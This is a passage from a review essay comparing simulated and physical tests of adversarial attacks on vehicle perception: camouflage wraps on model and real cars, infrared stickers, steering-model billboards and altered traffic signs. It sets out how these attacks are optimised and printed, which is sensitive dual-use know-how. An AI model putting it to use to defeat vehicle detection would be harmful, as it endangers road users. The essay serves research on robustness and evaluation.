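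The FPA results are the easiest to interpret, because the clean scores in the two halves are similar, especially for YOLOv5 and DETR. The pattern kept almost all of its effect against SSD and DETR but only 62% against YOLOv5, the detector it was optimised to defeat. In CARLA, YOLOv5 was the most vulnerable of the four detectors, losing 91% of its clean score. On the printed model it lost 56%, less than SSD or DETR, so a simulated test can misidentify the most vulnerable detector. The optimiser may have exploited details of YOLOv5 that did not survive printing. But RAUCA, which was made against YOLOv3, also kept less of its effect against YOLOv5 (49%) than against SSD (85%) or DETR (99%), so YOLOv5 may instead cope better with photographs than with CARLA images.

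In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the physical success rate was between 86% and 89% of the simulated rate in all three groups of detectors, but the retained share cannot be calculated because the clean failure rates are missing. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to CARLA's scenes, which do not reproduce the places where they photographed the scale model, but they did not test that explanation.

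Liang and colleagues say only that real conditions were harder than simulated ones, and they plot their results without giving the numbers. *R-PGA* provides some figures, because GCAC is among the patterns it printed. On that model car, GCAC lowered YOLOv3's score from 0.913 to 0.562, a drop of 38%. In CARLA, GCAC had removed 77% of the clean score in *R-PGA*'s test and 98% in the test by GCAC's creators.

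### A model is not a small real car

A 1:24 model photographed from 30 cm fills the same part of the picture as a real car at 7.2 metres, and the perspective is identical. Sunlight also reaches both in the same way, because the sun is so far away. Most other things about the scene do not shrink with the model.

Focus is the clearest case. A lens can focus sharply at only one distance at a time. If its opening has diameter $A$ and it focuses at distance $D_1$, a point at distance $D_2$ spreads into a disc whose angular width is roughly

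$$b \approx A\left|\frac{1}{D_1}-\frac{1}{D_2}\right|$$

Dividing both distances by 24 while keeping the same phone makes $b$ 24 times larger. For example, if a phone with a 4 mm opening is focused on the near end of a 20 cm model from 30 cm away, the far end blurs over about 2.4 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide that covers 70°. For a full-size car at the equivalent distance, the blur is a tenth of a pixel. Behind the model, a wall 3 metres from the phone blurs over more than 5 pixels. The detector therefore gets a partly blurred pattern in front of a very blurred background, whereas CARLA's pictures normally have no such blur in either.

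The background is also out of scale. Zhou and colleagues photographed their models on an asphalt road, where a 1 cm stone next to a 1:12 car looks like a 12 cm cobble. A detector's output can depend on the surroundings, so the oversized road texture may change the result with or without camouflage.

Indoor lighting is uneven at this scale. A lamp half a metre from the near end of a 20 cm model lights that end almost twice as brightly as the far end. The phone can also cast a shadow or show up as a reflection, because a 16 cm phone held 30 cm from a 1:24 model is equivalent to an object almost 4 metres long standing 7 metres from a real car.

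Fog is harder to reproduce at small scale because the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance. To have the same effect on a 1:12 scene, fog has to be 12 times denser. Fog that blocks half the light from a real car 10 metres away would block only about 6% from a model at the matching 83 cm. A smoke machine can make denser fog, but Zhou and colleagues say they could not keep the density constant. Their results support this, since in the smoke the car with DAS on it scored 0.793 and the clean car 0.721, as if the camouflage had helped the detector.

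Even the camera distance can be uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report distances of 5, 10 and 15 cm. A 1:12 E-Tron is about 41 cm long, and photographing its whole side from 15 cm would take a lens that covers more than 100°, much wider than a phone's main camera. Either many photographs cut off part of the car, or the unit is a misprint. Distances of 50 to 150 cm would correspond to 6 to 18 metres at full size, close to the 5 to 20 metres in CARLA.

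Detectors trained on photographs of real cars readily detect toy cars, with clean scores between 0.91 and 0.995 in the FPA and *R-PGA* tests. Using a scale model also avoids the enlargement that Di and colleagues needed for the Peugeot. But a pattern may affect detection of a toy differently from detection of a real car, because blur and coarse backgrounds could weaken the pattern more or less than they weaken the detector. I would therefore treat a scale-model score as neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the pattern would do at full size.

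### Does CARLA rank the attacks correctly?

Someone choosing which pattern to print, or which defence to work on first, may need only the ranking of the attacks. The ranking is also less sensitive to the problems above, since each study uses the same scale model, phone and background for every pattern. The next table gives AP@0.5 in CARLA and then on the scale model for every pattern tested in both, using one detector per study.

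| Camouflage | Zhou and colleagues, YOLOv3 | *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, YOLOv5 | *R-PGA*, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 / 0.770 | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.525 / 0.913 |
| DAS | 0.638 / 0.756 | | |
| FCA | 0.555 / 0.493 | 0.563 / 0.862 | |
| DTA | 0.507 / 0.339 | 0.517 / 0.875 | 0.346 / 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.439 / 0.231 | 0.438 / 0.675 | 0.193 / 0.328 |
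| RAUCA | 0.304 / 0.195 | 0.148 / 0.586 | |
| GRAC | | | 0.152 / 0.627 |
| GCAC | | | 0.121 / 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | | | 0.112 / 0.345 |
| FPA | | 0.088 / 0.442 | |
| R-PGA | | | 0.023 / 0.284 |

(GRAC and RAUCA-E2E are both from 2025. RAUCA-E2E is a later version of RAUCA.)

Zhou and colleagues' five patterns rank in the same order in simulation and on the printed model. In the FPA study, the top three patterns against YOLOv5 also keep their order, with ACTIVE third, and only the two weakest, FCA and DTA, swap places. Across the study's four detectors, 35 of the 40 pairs of patterns keep their order, and all five reversals involve FCA. In *R-PGA*, 12 of 15 pairs keep their order, and all three reversals involve ACTIVE, which rises from fifth in CARLA to second on the model.

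ACTIVE moved up the ranking mostly because of the low-light results. In normal light, GCAC and ACTIVE scored almost the same on the scale model, 0.235 and 0.243. In low light, GCAC's score rose to 0.815, so the detector found most of the cars again, while ACTIVE's rose only to 0.396. In the normal-light photographs alone, 14 of the 15 pairs are in the same order as in CARLA, although some of the differences are only about 0.01.

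A second table in *R-PGA*, on transfer to larger models, repeats the CARLA scores for YOLOv3 but lists several of them under different patterns, giving ACTIVE 0.346 and DTA 0.193. This looks like a copying mistake, because the scores are in the same order as the first table's rows but the column headings are in a different order. Every other comparison here also has ACTIVE beating DTA in CARLA.

Across the three studies, 57 of 65 pairs of patterns (88%) rank in the same order in CARLA and on the printed models. This somewhat overstates CARLA's accuracy, because each study's new camouflage ranks first in both tests, and its creators had good reason to apply it carefully and little reason to publish if it lost. Without those patterns, 32 of 40 pairs (80%) agree, compared with about half by chance. The pairs also aren't independent, since one unusual pattern can cause several reversals.

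Small differences between patterns are unreliable. With 100 photographs per pattern, two detection rates near 50% can differ by up to about 14 points through chance alone, and photographs of one car in a few places provide less information than that calculation assumes. In the FPA study, FCA and ACTIVE effectively tied against DETR on the scale model, scoring 0.621 and 0.607. FCA had been far ahead in CARLA, at 0.389 against 0.629, so a large lead in simulation can also disappear. Rankings can change between simulated tests too. Zhou and colleagues ran a second CARLA test in 16 new weathers, where FCA beat DTA against YOLOv3, reversing their main result.

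The absolute numbers transfer much less well than the order. ACTIVE's retained share is 207% in Zhou and colleagues' test, 59% in the FPA test and 176% in *R-PGA*. Some of that variation comes from the different detectors and clean baselines, but the physical results also differ. Against YOLOv3, DTA removed 56% of the clean score on Zhou and colleagues' model and 9% on the one in *R-PGA*. ACTIVE removed 70% and 64%, so the *R-PGA* test was not uniformly harder. The two groups may have printed DTA's repeating tile at different sizes, but ACTIVE is also a tile, so size alone would explain the gap only if DTA were more sensitive to it.

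This also complicates the argument in *R-PGA* that CARLA's coarse simulation is a main reason earlier camouflage is fragile. Removing the relighting component weakened the attack, raising average precision over six detectors from 0.068 to 0.126, but that comparison took place in CARLA. On the model car, ACTIVE came within 0.045 of the new pattern, despite being three years older and using a simpler renderer. More realistic rendering may well help in the real world, but showing this would require printing patterns made with and without relighting and photographing both.

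*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* tested its camouflage against bird's-eye-view perception on a full-size Audi, with 150 samples per pattern, although it is sometimes grouped with the scale-model tests. Its simulated and physical tests use different measures, so the results can't be used to calculate what share of the simulated effect carried over to the real car, but they can be used to compare how the patterns ranked. The new pattern beat CNCA against both the larger and smaller versions of the main victim model, in CARLA and on the real car. With only two patterns, the rankings had an even chance of matching by luck.

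## Tests on a full-size car

A full-size car avoids the blur and oversized backgrounds that complicate scale-model tests, but few researchers have wrapped one in camouflage. Di and colleagues wrapped a Peugeot 307 and also reported results for the same camouflage method in simulation and on a 1:24 model. On the real car, the camouflage raised the miss rate of the detector YOLOv5 by 13 percentage points, compared with 31 in simulation. For the two other detectors tested in all three settings, it raised the miss rate on the real car by 6 points or less.

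### Fitting the pattern to a different car

Cai, Di and colleagues (2025) presented the pattern in *Vehicle robust adversarial texture generation based on data augmentation*. They optimised it against YOLOv3, using training pictures with varied brightness and contrast. After each round of training, they added noise to the pattern to imitate real conditions.

Di and colleagues moved the pattern to the Peugeot panel by panel. If $u_s$ is a point on the flat image of the old panel, its place on the new one is

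$$u_t = D\,S\,u_s + t$$

where $D$ turns or mirrors the pattern so that it faces the right way, $S$ stretches it horizontally and vertically by separate factors, and $t$ slides it into position. A further adjustment rotated and resized each region by the same factor in both directions, which preserves shapes but cannot fill a panel with different proportions. If a door is 20% longer than the original but no taller, a pattern enlarged to fit its length loses a sixth of its height.

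They blended the seams with Poisson image fusion, which keeps the differences between adjacent pixels but shifts the colours until the edges match. The shift can spread well into a panel, so the blended colours may differ from the optimised ones.

The pattern also had to be enlarged about 24 times in each direction from the scale-model version. SwinIR, the network that filled in the missing detail, was trained to add detail that looks plausible, whether or not it fools a detector. Di and colleagues list the enlargement among the causes of the loss, but it probably matters only in close-up photographs. From 12 metres, a camera captures no more detail on the real car than it does on the model from 50 centimetres, so most of the added detail averages out.

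Before printing, they checked the colours with a non-printability score:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{p \in T}\; \min_{c \in C}\, \lVert p - c \rVert$$

The score adds up the distance from each pixel $p$ of the pattern $T$ to the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours the printer can produce. A low total means most of the colours are printable. Di and colleagues don't report the score or how many colours they changed. The check also takes place before printing, so it can't show how the finished film looked in sunlight.

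### The photographs

The daytime set has 394 photographs, taken from the ground and a rooftop in two sessions a week apart. They include both the clean and the camouflaged car, but the study does not give a count for each. Di and colleagues later took 200 photographs of the camouflaged car between late afternoon and twilight, and 26 from a drone.

They ran six detectors on the daytime photographs. All six used publicly available weights trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Three of the six also have results for the simulation and the model car. The table gives their miss rates without and with the camouflage, and the retained share calculated from them.

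| Detector | Simulation | 1:24 model | Peugeot 307 | Retained on model | Retained on Peugeot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% | −38% | 43% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% | 22% | 17% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% | 60% | 5% |

Di and colleagues put the reduction in the attack's strength at "approximately 60%" compared with simulation. That figure fits only the result for YOLOv5, where the attack lost the least, 57% of its simulated effect. It lost 83% on YOLOv8 and 95% on RT-DETR. The average effect across the three detectors was 81% smaller than in simulation.

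The relative effect fell even further, because the detectors found the clean Peugeot more reliably than the clean simulated car. The camouflage removed 43% of YOLOv5's successful detections in simulation and 14% on the Peugeot. The proportion fell from 48% to 6% for YOLOv8, and from 58% to 2.5% for RT-DETR.

The camouflage had almost no effect on the real car when measured by AP50–95, a stricter score. AP50–95 averages a detector's precision over ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also rewards boxes that fit the car closely. The camouflage lowered this score by 35 to 46 points in simulation. On the Peugeot, it lowered YOLOv5's score by 2 points, while the scores of YOLOv8 and RT-DETR rose slightly.

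Some of the changes in miss rate on the Peugeot could also be due to chance. If half of the 394 photographs show the camouflaged car, YOLOv5's increase of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so its retained share could be between roughly 23% and 62%. YOLOv8's increase of 6 points has a margin of about 5, and RT-DETR's 2.5% would be five photographs in which it missed the car. The true uncertainty is larger, because successive photographs taken while walking around one parked car are much alike.

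The study reports no simulated or scale-model results for the other three detectors. With the camouflage, the miss rate of YOLO11, a newer relative of YOLOv5, rose from 4.39% to 7.35%. SSD's miss rate fell from 14.10% to 12.70%, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 13.60% to 10.40%, but both decreases could easily be due to chance. AP@0.5 fell for all three detectors, by at most 5.4 points.

### Why YOLOv5 found more of the model cars

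On the scale model, YOLOv5 found 80% of the cars with the camouflage and 68% without it, but its precision fell from 97.40% to 45.13% with the camouflage. These figures imply that the number of wrong boxes rose from about 2 to about 97 per hundred cars.

Only 20 of those hundred camouflaged models went undetected, so many of the wrong boxes probably appeared alongside a correct one. Detectors usually discard an overlapping box only when a higher-scoring box has the same label, so they can report a single car as both a car and a suitcase. YOLOv5 may also have drawn extra "car" boxes around parts of the model. Whether the attack succeeded depends on its purpose, because the wrong boxes would not hide a vehicle but might make a driving system brake for an object that isn't there.

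That accounts for the lower precision, but not for the 12 extra cars found. The clean model may have been photographed in harder conditions. The scoring software could also explain the difference. Ultralytics, the package Di and colleagues cite for the YOLO detectors, normally reports precision and recall at the confidence level that best balances them. This level can differ between the clean and camouflaged sets, and a lower one for the camouflaged set would produce more correct boxes and more wrong ones. Di and colleagues state a fixed threshold of 0.25, but do not say whether they calculated the published rates at that threshold.

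RT-DETR failed in the opposite way. It missed 63% of the camouflaged models, but its precision stayed at 98.58% because it reported hardly any wrong boxes. An undetected car produces no box, so it does not lower precision. Cai, Di and colleagues (2024) warned about this in *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, which reported precision as its only detection score in an earlier test on 1:24 models.

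### Too many things changed at once

Di and colleagues attribute the weak result on the real car to the transfer between car shapes, the enlargement, the printing, the outdoor light and the robustness of detectors trained on COCO. Each explanation is plausible, but the car's shape, the pattern's material, the light, the camera positions and the clean miss rate all changed together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

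The change of shape would be the easiest to isolate, since testing it would require no printing. Putting the adapted pattern on a digital Peugeot would show how much of its effect survived the stretching and cropping, but the study reports no such test.

Some of the loss may come from the simulation itself. In their 2024 work, the same researchers drew the camouflaged car with a simple renderer and pasted it into pictures from CARLA, and the simulated stage here may have used the same procedure. *ACTIVE* (2023) shows how much the rendering method can matter. With FCA drawn in this way, YOLOv3's AP@0.5 was 52.05, compared with 99.57 for a normal car. When the whole car was rendered in Unreal Engine, the software on which CARLA runs, the score with FCA was 92.28, so about 85% of the effect disappeared while the test was still in simulation.

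The size of the simulated effect is uncertain too. Cai and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that the original camouflage lowered YOLOv5's precision in simulation from 75.4% to 36.2%. The later study reports a smaller fall, from 78.39% to 52.12%, and doesn't explain the difference. A different simulated effect would change every retained share in the table.

The detectors' robustness can't explain the loss by itself, because every stage used the same kind of pretrained detector. It could matter if detectors recognise real cars with higher confidence than simulated or toy ones, and the miss rates without camouflage suggest that they do. In one photograph of the Peugeot, the camouflage lowered a detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, still far above the threshold of 0.25. The same reduction would hide a car that started at 0.35. An equal drop in confidence could therefore cause many misses among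 simulated or toy cars and almost none among real ones. Publishing the confidence scores for every image would show whether this happened.

Camera angle probably contributed to the high clean miss rates in simulation. The 2024 work used a widely shared set of CARLA images that includes steep views from above. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that detection of the car in those images dropped rapidly once the camera was more than 45° above the horizontal. If Di and colleagues used the same set, the car was hard to detect in many of their simulated views even without an attack, whereas most of their daytime photographs were taken from the ground.

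The photographs also don't show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern and how much would come from any strange, multicoloured wrap. In Cai and colleagues' simulated test, a pattern of random noise lowered precision, averaged over five detectors, from 72.5% to 61.2%, and the optimised camouflage lowered it to 42.9%. The fall from random noise was 38% as large as the fall from the camouflage. Nobody wrapped the Peugeot in a random pattern, so part of YOLOv5's 13-point increase could come simply from the car having an unusual wrap.

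Fine detail lost in printing and photography may also help explain why so little of the effect remained on the Peugeot. In *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested patterns meant to make a detector label 1:24 model cars as something else. A pattern aimed at "person" survived printing better than one aimed at "bird". They think the bird pattern depends more on fine features such as plumage. But the printed patterns still considerably disrupted detection of the model cars, so lost detail is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the Peugeot result.

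### The evening and drone photographs

In the evening photographs, YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the camouflaged cars, down from 17.0% in daylight. Faster R-CNN's miss rate fell from 10.4% to 0.5%, and SSD's from 12.7% to zero. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage, because the camera no longer captures its fine detail and the detectors rely more on the car's outline, wheels and windows.

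This conclusion is not secure, because there are no evening photographs of the clean car. The results for Faster R-CNN and SSD point to a different explanation. In daylight, these detectors missed about 14% of clean cars, and the camouflage did not raise that rate. In the evening they missed almost nothing, which a weaker attack cannot explain. The evening photographs must have been easier for some other reason, such as closer or more favourable camera positions.

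The YOLOv5 result is a little more informative. The miss rate without camouflage cannot be below zero, so the camouflage added at most 7.6 points in the evening, compared with 13.1 in daylight. The attack's effect shrank, at least in this sample, but the cause could be the dimmer light or the easier photographs. *R-PGA* tested scale models and found that some patterns weaken greatly in low light and others only slightly, so Di and colleagues' explanation may well be right for this pattern.

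The results from the drone photographs look more alarming. From above, YOLOv5 labelled the camouflaged Peugeot a "snowboard", Faster R-CNN labelled it a "bottle", and both YOLOv9 and DETR labelled it a "cell phone". Di and colleagues suggest that the attack is especially effective from this angle because the pattern covers the roof while the wheels and grille are out of sight. Again, there are no photographs of the clean car for comparison. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that a detector labelled the simulated car "cell phone" from overhead even without camouflage. Cars seen from directly above are rare in these detectors' training photographs, so the strange labels may have little to do with the pattern. With only 26 images and no miss rates, the drone test can't show whether the pattern caused them.

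### Infrared stickers kept almost all of their effect

*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more successful attack on real cars. The attack targets detectors that use thermal cameras, which record the infrared radiation a surface gives off. The stickers are aluminium film 0.08 mm thick. Aluminium emits much less infrared radiation than a painted car body at the same temperature, so each sticker appears as a dark shape. The optimiser adjusted only the outlines and positions of five stickers, so there were no colours to reproduce.

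The simulated and physical tests in this study are comparable. Zhu and colleagues photographed a Mercedes-Benz A200L with a thermal camera and used the pictures to build a digital version of it. They then tested the stickers on the digital car, on heated 1:24 models and on two real A200Ls, using the same Faster R-CNN detector each time. They counted an attack as successful if the detector did not find the car with a confidence of at least 0.6. At each stage, they also tested a clean car and one with randomly shaped stickers.

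| Failure to detect the car | Simulation | 1:24 model | Real cars, engines running |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stickers | 2.10% | 19.08% | 0.66% |
| Random stickers | 18.26% | 35.37% | 6.21% |
| Adversarial stickers | 96.31% | 84.86% | 91.49% |
| Retained share | – | 70% | 96% |
| Retained share after subtracting random stickers | – | 63% | 109% |

On the real cars, the stickers kept 96% of the effect they had in simulation. The figure rises to 109% after subtracting the result for random stickers, which isolates the contribution of the optimised shapes. The attack still succeeded 88.42% of the time when the engines had been off for an hour.

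However, the simulated views ranged from level with the car to directly overhead, while the real camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high. The 3,688 real images also come from only 30 videos, so there are far fewer independent views than images. Neither problem is likely to explain a success rate above 90% when the clean cars were missed less than 1% of the time.

The result shows that a real car which is easy to detect when clean can still be easy to hide, but not which difference from the Peugeot test was responsible. Zhu and colleagues simulated the same type of car that they later covered, used simple shapes, and attacked the detector they had optimised the shapes for. Di and colleagues adapted a detailed colour pattern to a different car and tested it on detectors other than YOLOv3. The confidence thresholds also differ. A car detected with a confidence of 0.5 counts as hidden in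 the infrared study but as found in the Peugeot study.

In the two studies, the results on scale models and real cars also differed in opposite directions. The infrared stickers worked better on the real cars than on the scale models. Against RT-DETR, the visible-light camouflage kept 60% of its simulated effect on the scale model but only 5% on the Peugeot. A tester who used only the 1:24 models would have underestimated the stickers and greatly overestimated the camouflage.

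## Tests of billboards and road signs filmed from a moving car

In a drive-by test, researchers film a billboard or road sign from a car driving towards it and run the victim model on the video afterwards. The camera approaches the target only once, and the pattern grows from a small patch to a large part of the picture as the car gets closer. In the Peugeot test, by contrast, somebody walked around a stationary car with a camera. The best-known drive-by tests date from 2018 and 2019. Some of them target small networks that turn camera images directly into a steering angle. The earliest of these is *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018).

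### One image for the whole approach

A pattern that works in only one frame is of little use, because the model can correct its steering in the next. Zhou, Li and colleagues therefore looked for a single billboard image $\Delta$ that causes a large error across all the frames of a drive:

$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_i L\big(f(x_i + p_i(\Delta)),\, A_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a frame, $p_i$ places the image on the billboard as it appears in that frame, $f$ is the steering model and $A_i$ is the correct steering angle. $L$ grows with the difference between the model's angle and the correct one. The method resembles expectation over transformation, but uses filmed views instead of random ones.

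To get those views, they put up a single-colour board with four contrasting corners, which the software used to locate the board in each frame. They drove towards it at 10 mph, along the middle of the lane and slightly to either side of the middle. During optimisation, the software uses each frame to change only the few pixels that most affect the steering angle in that frame. This limits how often a change made for one frame overwrites a change made for another. The software keeps a new image if it increases the total error, and sometimes when it doesn't, so that the search can move on when it gets stuck.

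The optimisation also accounts for printing and light. A penalty multiplies a pixel's distances from all the printable colours, so it is zero if the printer can produce that colour exactly. Footage of the plain board also shows how the camera alters colours in the current weather. For example, if pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), appears in the video as (200, 200, 0), the software adds 55 to the red and green values when it transfers a change from the frame to the board. One correction per frame was enough because the shift was almost the same for every pixel. Colour remains a problem in newer work. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested a spinning LED display in front of real signs at fixed distances, and gives the difference between a stop sign's simulated and photographed red as a major reason for its differing physical results.

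### Mean error and dangerous frames

One of the two measures *DeepBillboard* uses is the mean steering-angle error, $M_0$. It is the average of $f(x_i') - f(x_i)$, where $f$ is the model's steering angle, $x_i'$ is the frame with the adversarial billboard and $x_i$ is the frame without it. Since the clean-frame output is already subtracted, $M_0$ measures the attack's effect in degrees. Errors to the left and right cancel out in the average.

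The other measure, $M_1$, is the share of frames in which the error exceeds a threshold. Zhou, Li and colleagues set the threshold at 19.8°, using the formula $v\,t\,\sin(\text{error})$ for how far a car travelling at speed $v$ drifts in time $t$. At 20 mph, an error of that size makes the car drift one metre in a third of a second.

The formula overstates the danger because it assumes that the car immediately travels in the direction of the steering error. One of the datasets records the angle of the steering wheel, which in an ordinary car turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels. If the model's output is also a steering-wheel angle, an error of 19.8° would move the car about 4 cm in that time. An error that lasted for the whole approach could still take the car out of its lane.

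### How much of the billboard's effect survived

In the digital tests, Zhou, Li and colleagues pasted patterns into 252 recorded frames from seven scenes in three public driving datasets. They tested four steering models, and the average steering error reached 41.93°. Dave_V1, based on an NVIDIA network, was off by more than 10° in six of the seven scenes. Dave_V3 was off by as little as 0.44° in one scene, probably in part because its training images showed only the road surface.

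The physical half of the study used a 6-by-4-foot billboard beside a straight campus road, filmed from a car travelling at 20 mph, starting about 100 feet away, in sunny, cloudy and dusk conditions. One pattern was meant to turn the steering left and another right. Dave_V1 was the only model attacked, and its average steering error ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°.

The maximum error was 37% lower in the physical test than in the digital one, but the tests differed too much for this to be a valid measure of how much the attack weakened. The digital maximum comes from 28 combinations of scene and model, and the physical one from six combinations of weather and direction with a single model. The roads and cameras also differed. The physical attack had an advantage, because the optimiser had worked on video of the same billboard that the researchers then tested.

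Their table of physical results allows a better comparison because it lists the expected error for each condition. This is the error when the software pasted the pattern into the videos used to make the pattern. The retained share below is the measured error divided by the expected error. All results are for Dave_V1.

| Weather | Direction | Expected error | Measured error | Retained share | Frames above 19.8° |
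|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 38% | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 77% | 19% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 50% | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 56% | 26% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 63% | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 32% | 0% |

On average, the printed billboards produced 53% of the expected effect, and the smallest loss was 23%. Zhou, Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the measured error was "only slightly smaller" in many cases.

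Weather made little difference to the billboards' effect. With both directions combined, they kept 56% of their expected effect in sun, 54% under cloud and 51% at dusk. The left and right patterns differed much more from each other within the same weather. The test covered 900 frames, of which 268 exceeded the threshold, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the table is closer to six independent observations than to 900.

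The two measures can also rank patterns differently. In sunshine, the right-turning billboard caused the larger average error, but the left-turning one pushed more frames over the threshold. The right-turning billboard's error must have been concentrated in part of the approach.

Printing and light explain only part of the missing 47%. The expected error was measured on the same frames that the optimiser used, so it would probably have been lower on any new drive, even without printing. The researchers could have measured this effect by filming another drive past the plain board at 20 mph and pasting the pattern into that video. The difference between the expected error and the error on the new video would show how much of the loss came from fitting the pattern to its training frames, and the rest would come from the real board.

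A human drove the car throughout, so the model's errors never changed what the camera saw next, as they do in closed-loop tests.

### PhysGAN's adversarial advertisements

*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) makes billboards that look like ordinary advertisements. One network generates the image from a 20-frame video clip, and another compares it with the original advertisement to keep the two similar. The loss also includes a term, $\beta e^{-l/\beta}$, that falls as the steering error $l$ grows. It falls most steeply when $l$ is small, so clips on which the model still steers correctly influence the image most.

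The digital half used three steering models and the same seven scenes as *DeepBillboard*, with 20 frames from each. For the physical half, Kong and colleagues filmed a printed board from a car at 20 mph, starting 70 feet away. They report mean squared errors. The table shows the square root of the average over the scenes, which is a typical error in degrees.

| Steering model | Digital, original advertisement | Digital, adversarial | Physical, original advertisement | Physical, adversarial |
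|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 1.8° | 10.2° | 1.5° | 8.6° |
| Cg23 | 1.9° | 8.6° | 1.5° | 10.0° |
| Rambo | 2.2° | 9.0° | 1.8° | 9.4° |

The attack looks about as strong on the road as in the digital test, and slightly stronger against two models. But the two tests used different scenes, and at least one victim model also differed, because Kong and colleagues trained Dave-2 on videos of the physical test site before attacking it there. A network trained on a few drives past one billboard may rely on that billboard, which would make the attack easier.

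The physical sample is also very small. A separate table lists Dave-2's error in each of 20 frames for two advertisements. The physical result for Dave-2, 8.6°, exactly matches the figure calculated from the 20 frames of an Apple Watch advertisement, so it appears to come from a single pass. The same calculation for a McDonald's advertisement gives 7.1°. The boards had little effect from a distance. Between the first ten frames and the last ten, the average size of the error rose from 3.2° to 11.2° for the Apple board and from 1.3° to 8.3° for the McDonald's board.

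Some of the published numbers are wrong. The introduction says the physical attack misled the "average steering angle" by up to 19.17°, but that is the error in a single frame, the last of the McDonald's drive. The average size of the error on that drive was 4.8°. Some results for the original advertisements are arithmetically impossible. In one scene, the mean squared error is listed as 3.06 and the largest error as 1.23°, but the mean squared error cannot exceed the square of the largest error, which is 1.51. Five of Cg23's seven digital results for the original advertisements are also identical to Dave-2's, which suggests a copying mistake. The errors for the original advertisements are probably small, but their exact values are unreliable.

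Kong and colleagues also describe an "online" test, in which a human driver, rather than the software, turned the wheel according to the errors calculated for Dave-2. The driver held each steering action for one second at 5 mph, and the car reached the kerb after ten seconds. The car strayed at most 1.5 metres from its path, compared to 0.47 metres with the original advertisement.

### Printed signs in DARTS

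The drive-by tests in *DARTS* target a system that finds circular signs and classifies them. Sitawarin and colleagues made altered traffic signs, as well as company logos and coloured shapes on blank discs that the classifier reads as traffic signs. They printed two examples of each kind as posters 30 inches across and mounted them on a pole. A camera behind the windscreen filmed each poster, starting about 25 metres away, as the car approached at 16 km/h. They made three runs and analysed every fifth frame.

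They do not report the number of frames. At that speed and 30 frames per second, one approach gives about 34 analysed frames, so three runs give roughly 100 per poster. The score excludes frames without a detection, so a poster that the system detected in 10 of 34 frames and misread in 9 of those 10 would score 90%.

The two altered traffic signs, picked because they did well in simulation, scored far higher on the road than the full simulated set. The two logos, picked in the same way, scored lower on the road (52.50%) than the 140 simulated attacks (65.07%). Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the logo attack had a harder target class, while the traffic sign attack only had to change one speed limit into another.

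A test on another classifier shows how much the selection matters. For the shapes on blank discs, the success rate was 6.00% over all the simulated attacks and 97.71% for the best printed poster. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the attack works better on the road than in simulation. The paper doesn't report the simulated success rates of the six printed posters, which would let a reader compare the same signs in both settings without more driving tests.

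### Production cars that remember signs

Newer drive-by tests use production cars, whose sign-recognition software is closed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four recent car models past printed attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each at 5 mph. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign function, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested whether the attacks transferred to other recognition models. Those earlier tests also used printed attacks, so the difference is not a loss from simulation to reality.

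Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. If the car has $m$ chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability $f_j$, the chances of success over the whole approach are

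$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

Given five chances per approach, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time succeeds in only 59% of approaches, because it must work every time. A false sign has to work only once, so one that works 52.5% of the time, like the logos in *DARTS*, succeeds in 98%. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but neighbouring frames are not. For three printed hiding attacks, Wang and colleagues' version of the formula reduced average frame success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%.

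Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent counterpart to the older paired tests in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make a poster that detectors read as a stop sign, although it does not say "STOP". For the digital test, they pasted the poster onto 1,000 photographs at random sizes and angles. For the physical test, they printed it 60 cm across and filmed it outdoors from 30 metres away to close range. In both tests, the attack succeeded if the detector reported a stop sign. The physical figures below are for a sunny day with the camera facing the poster.

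| Detector | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.8% | 94% |
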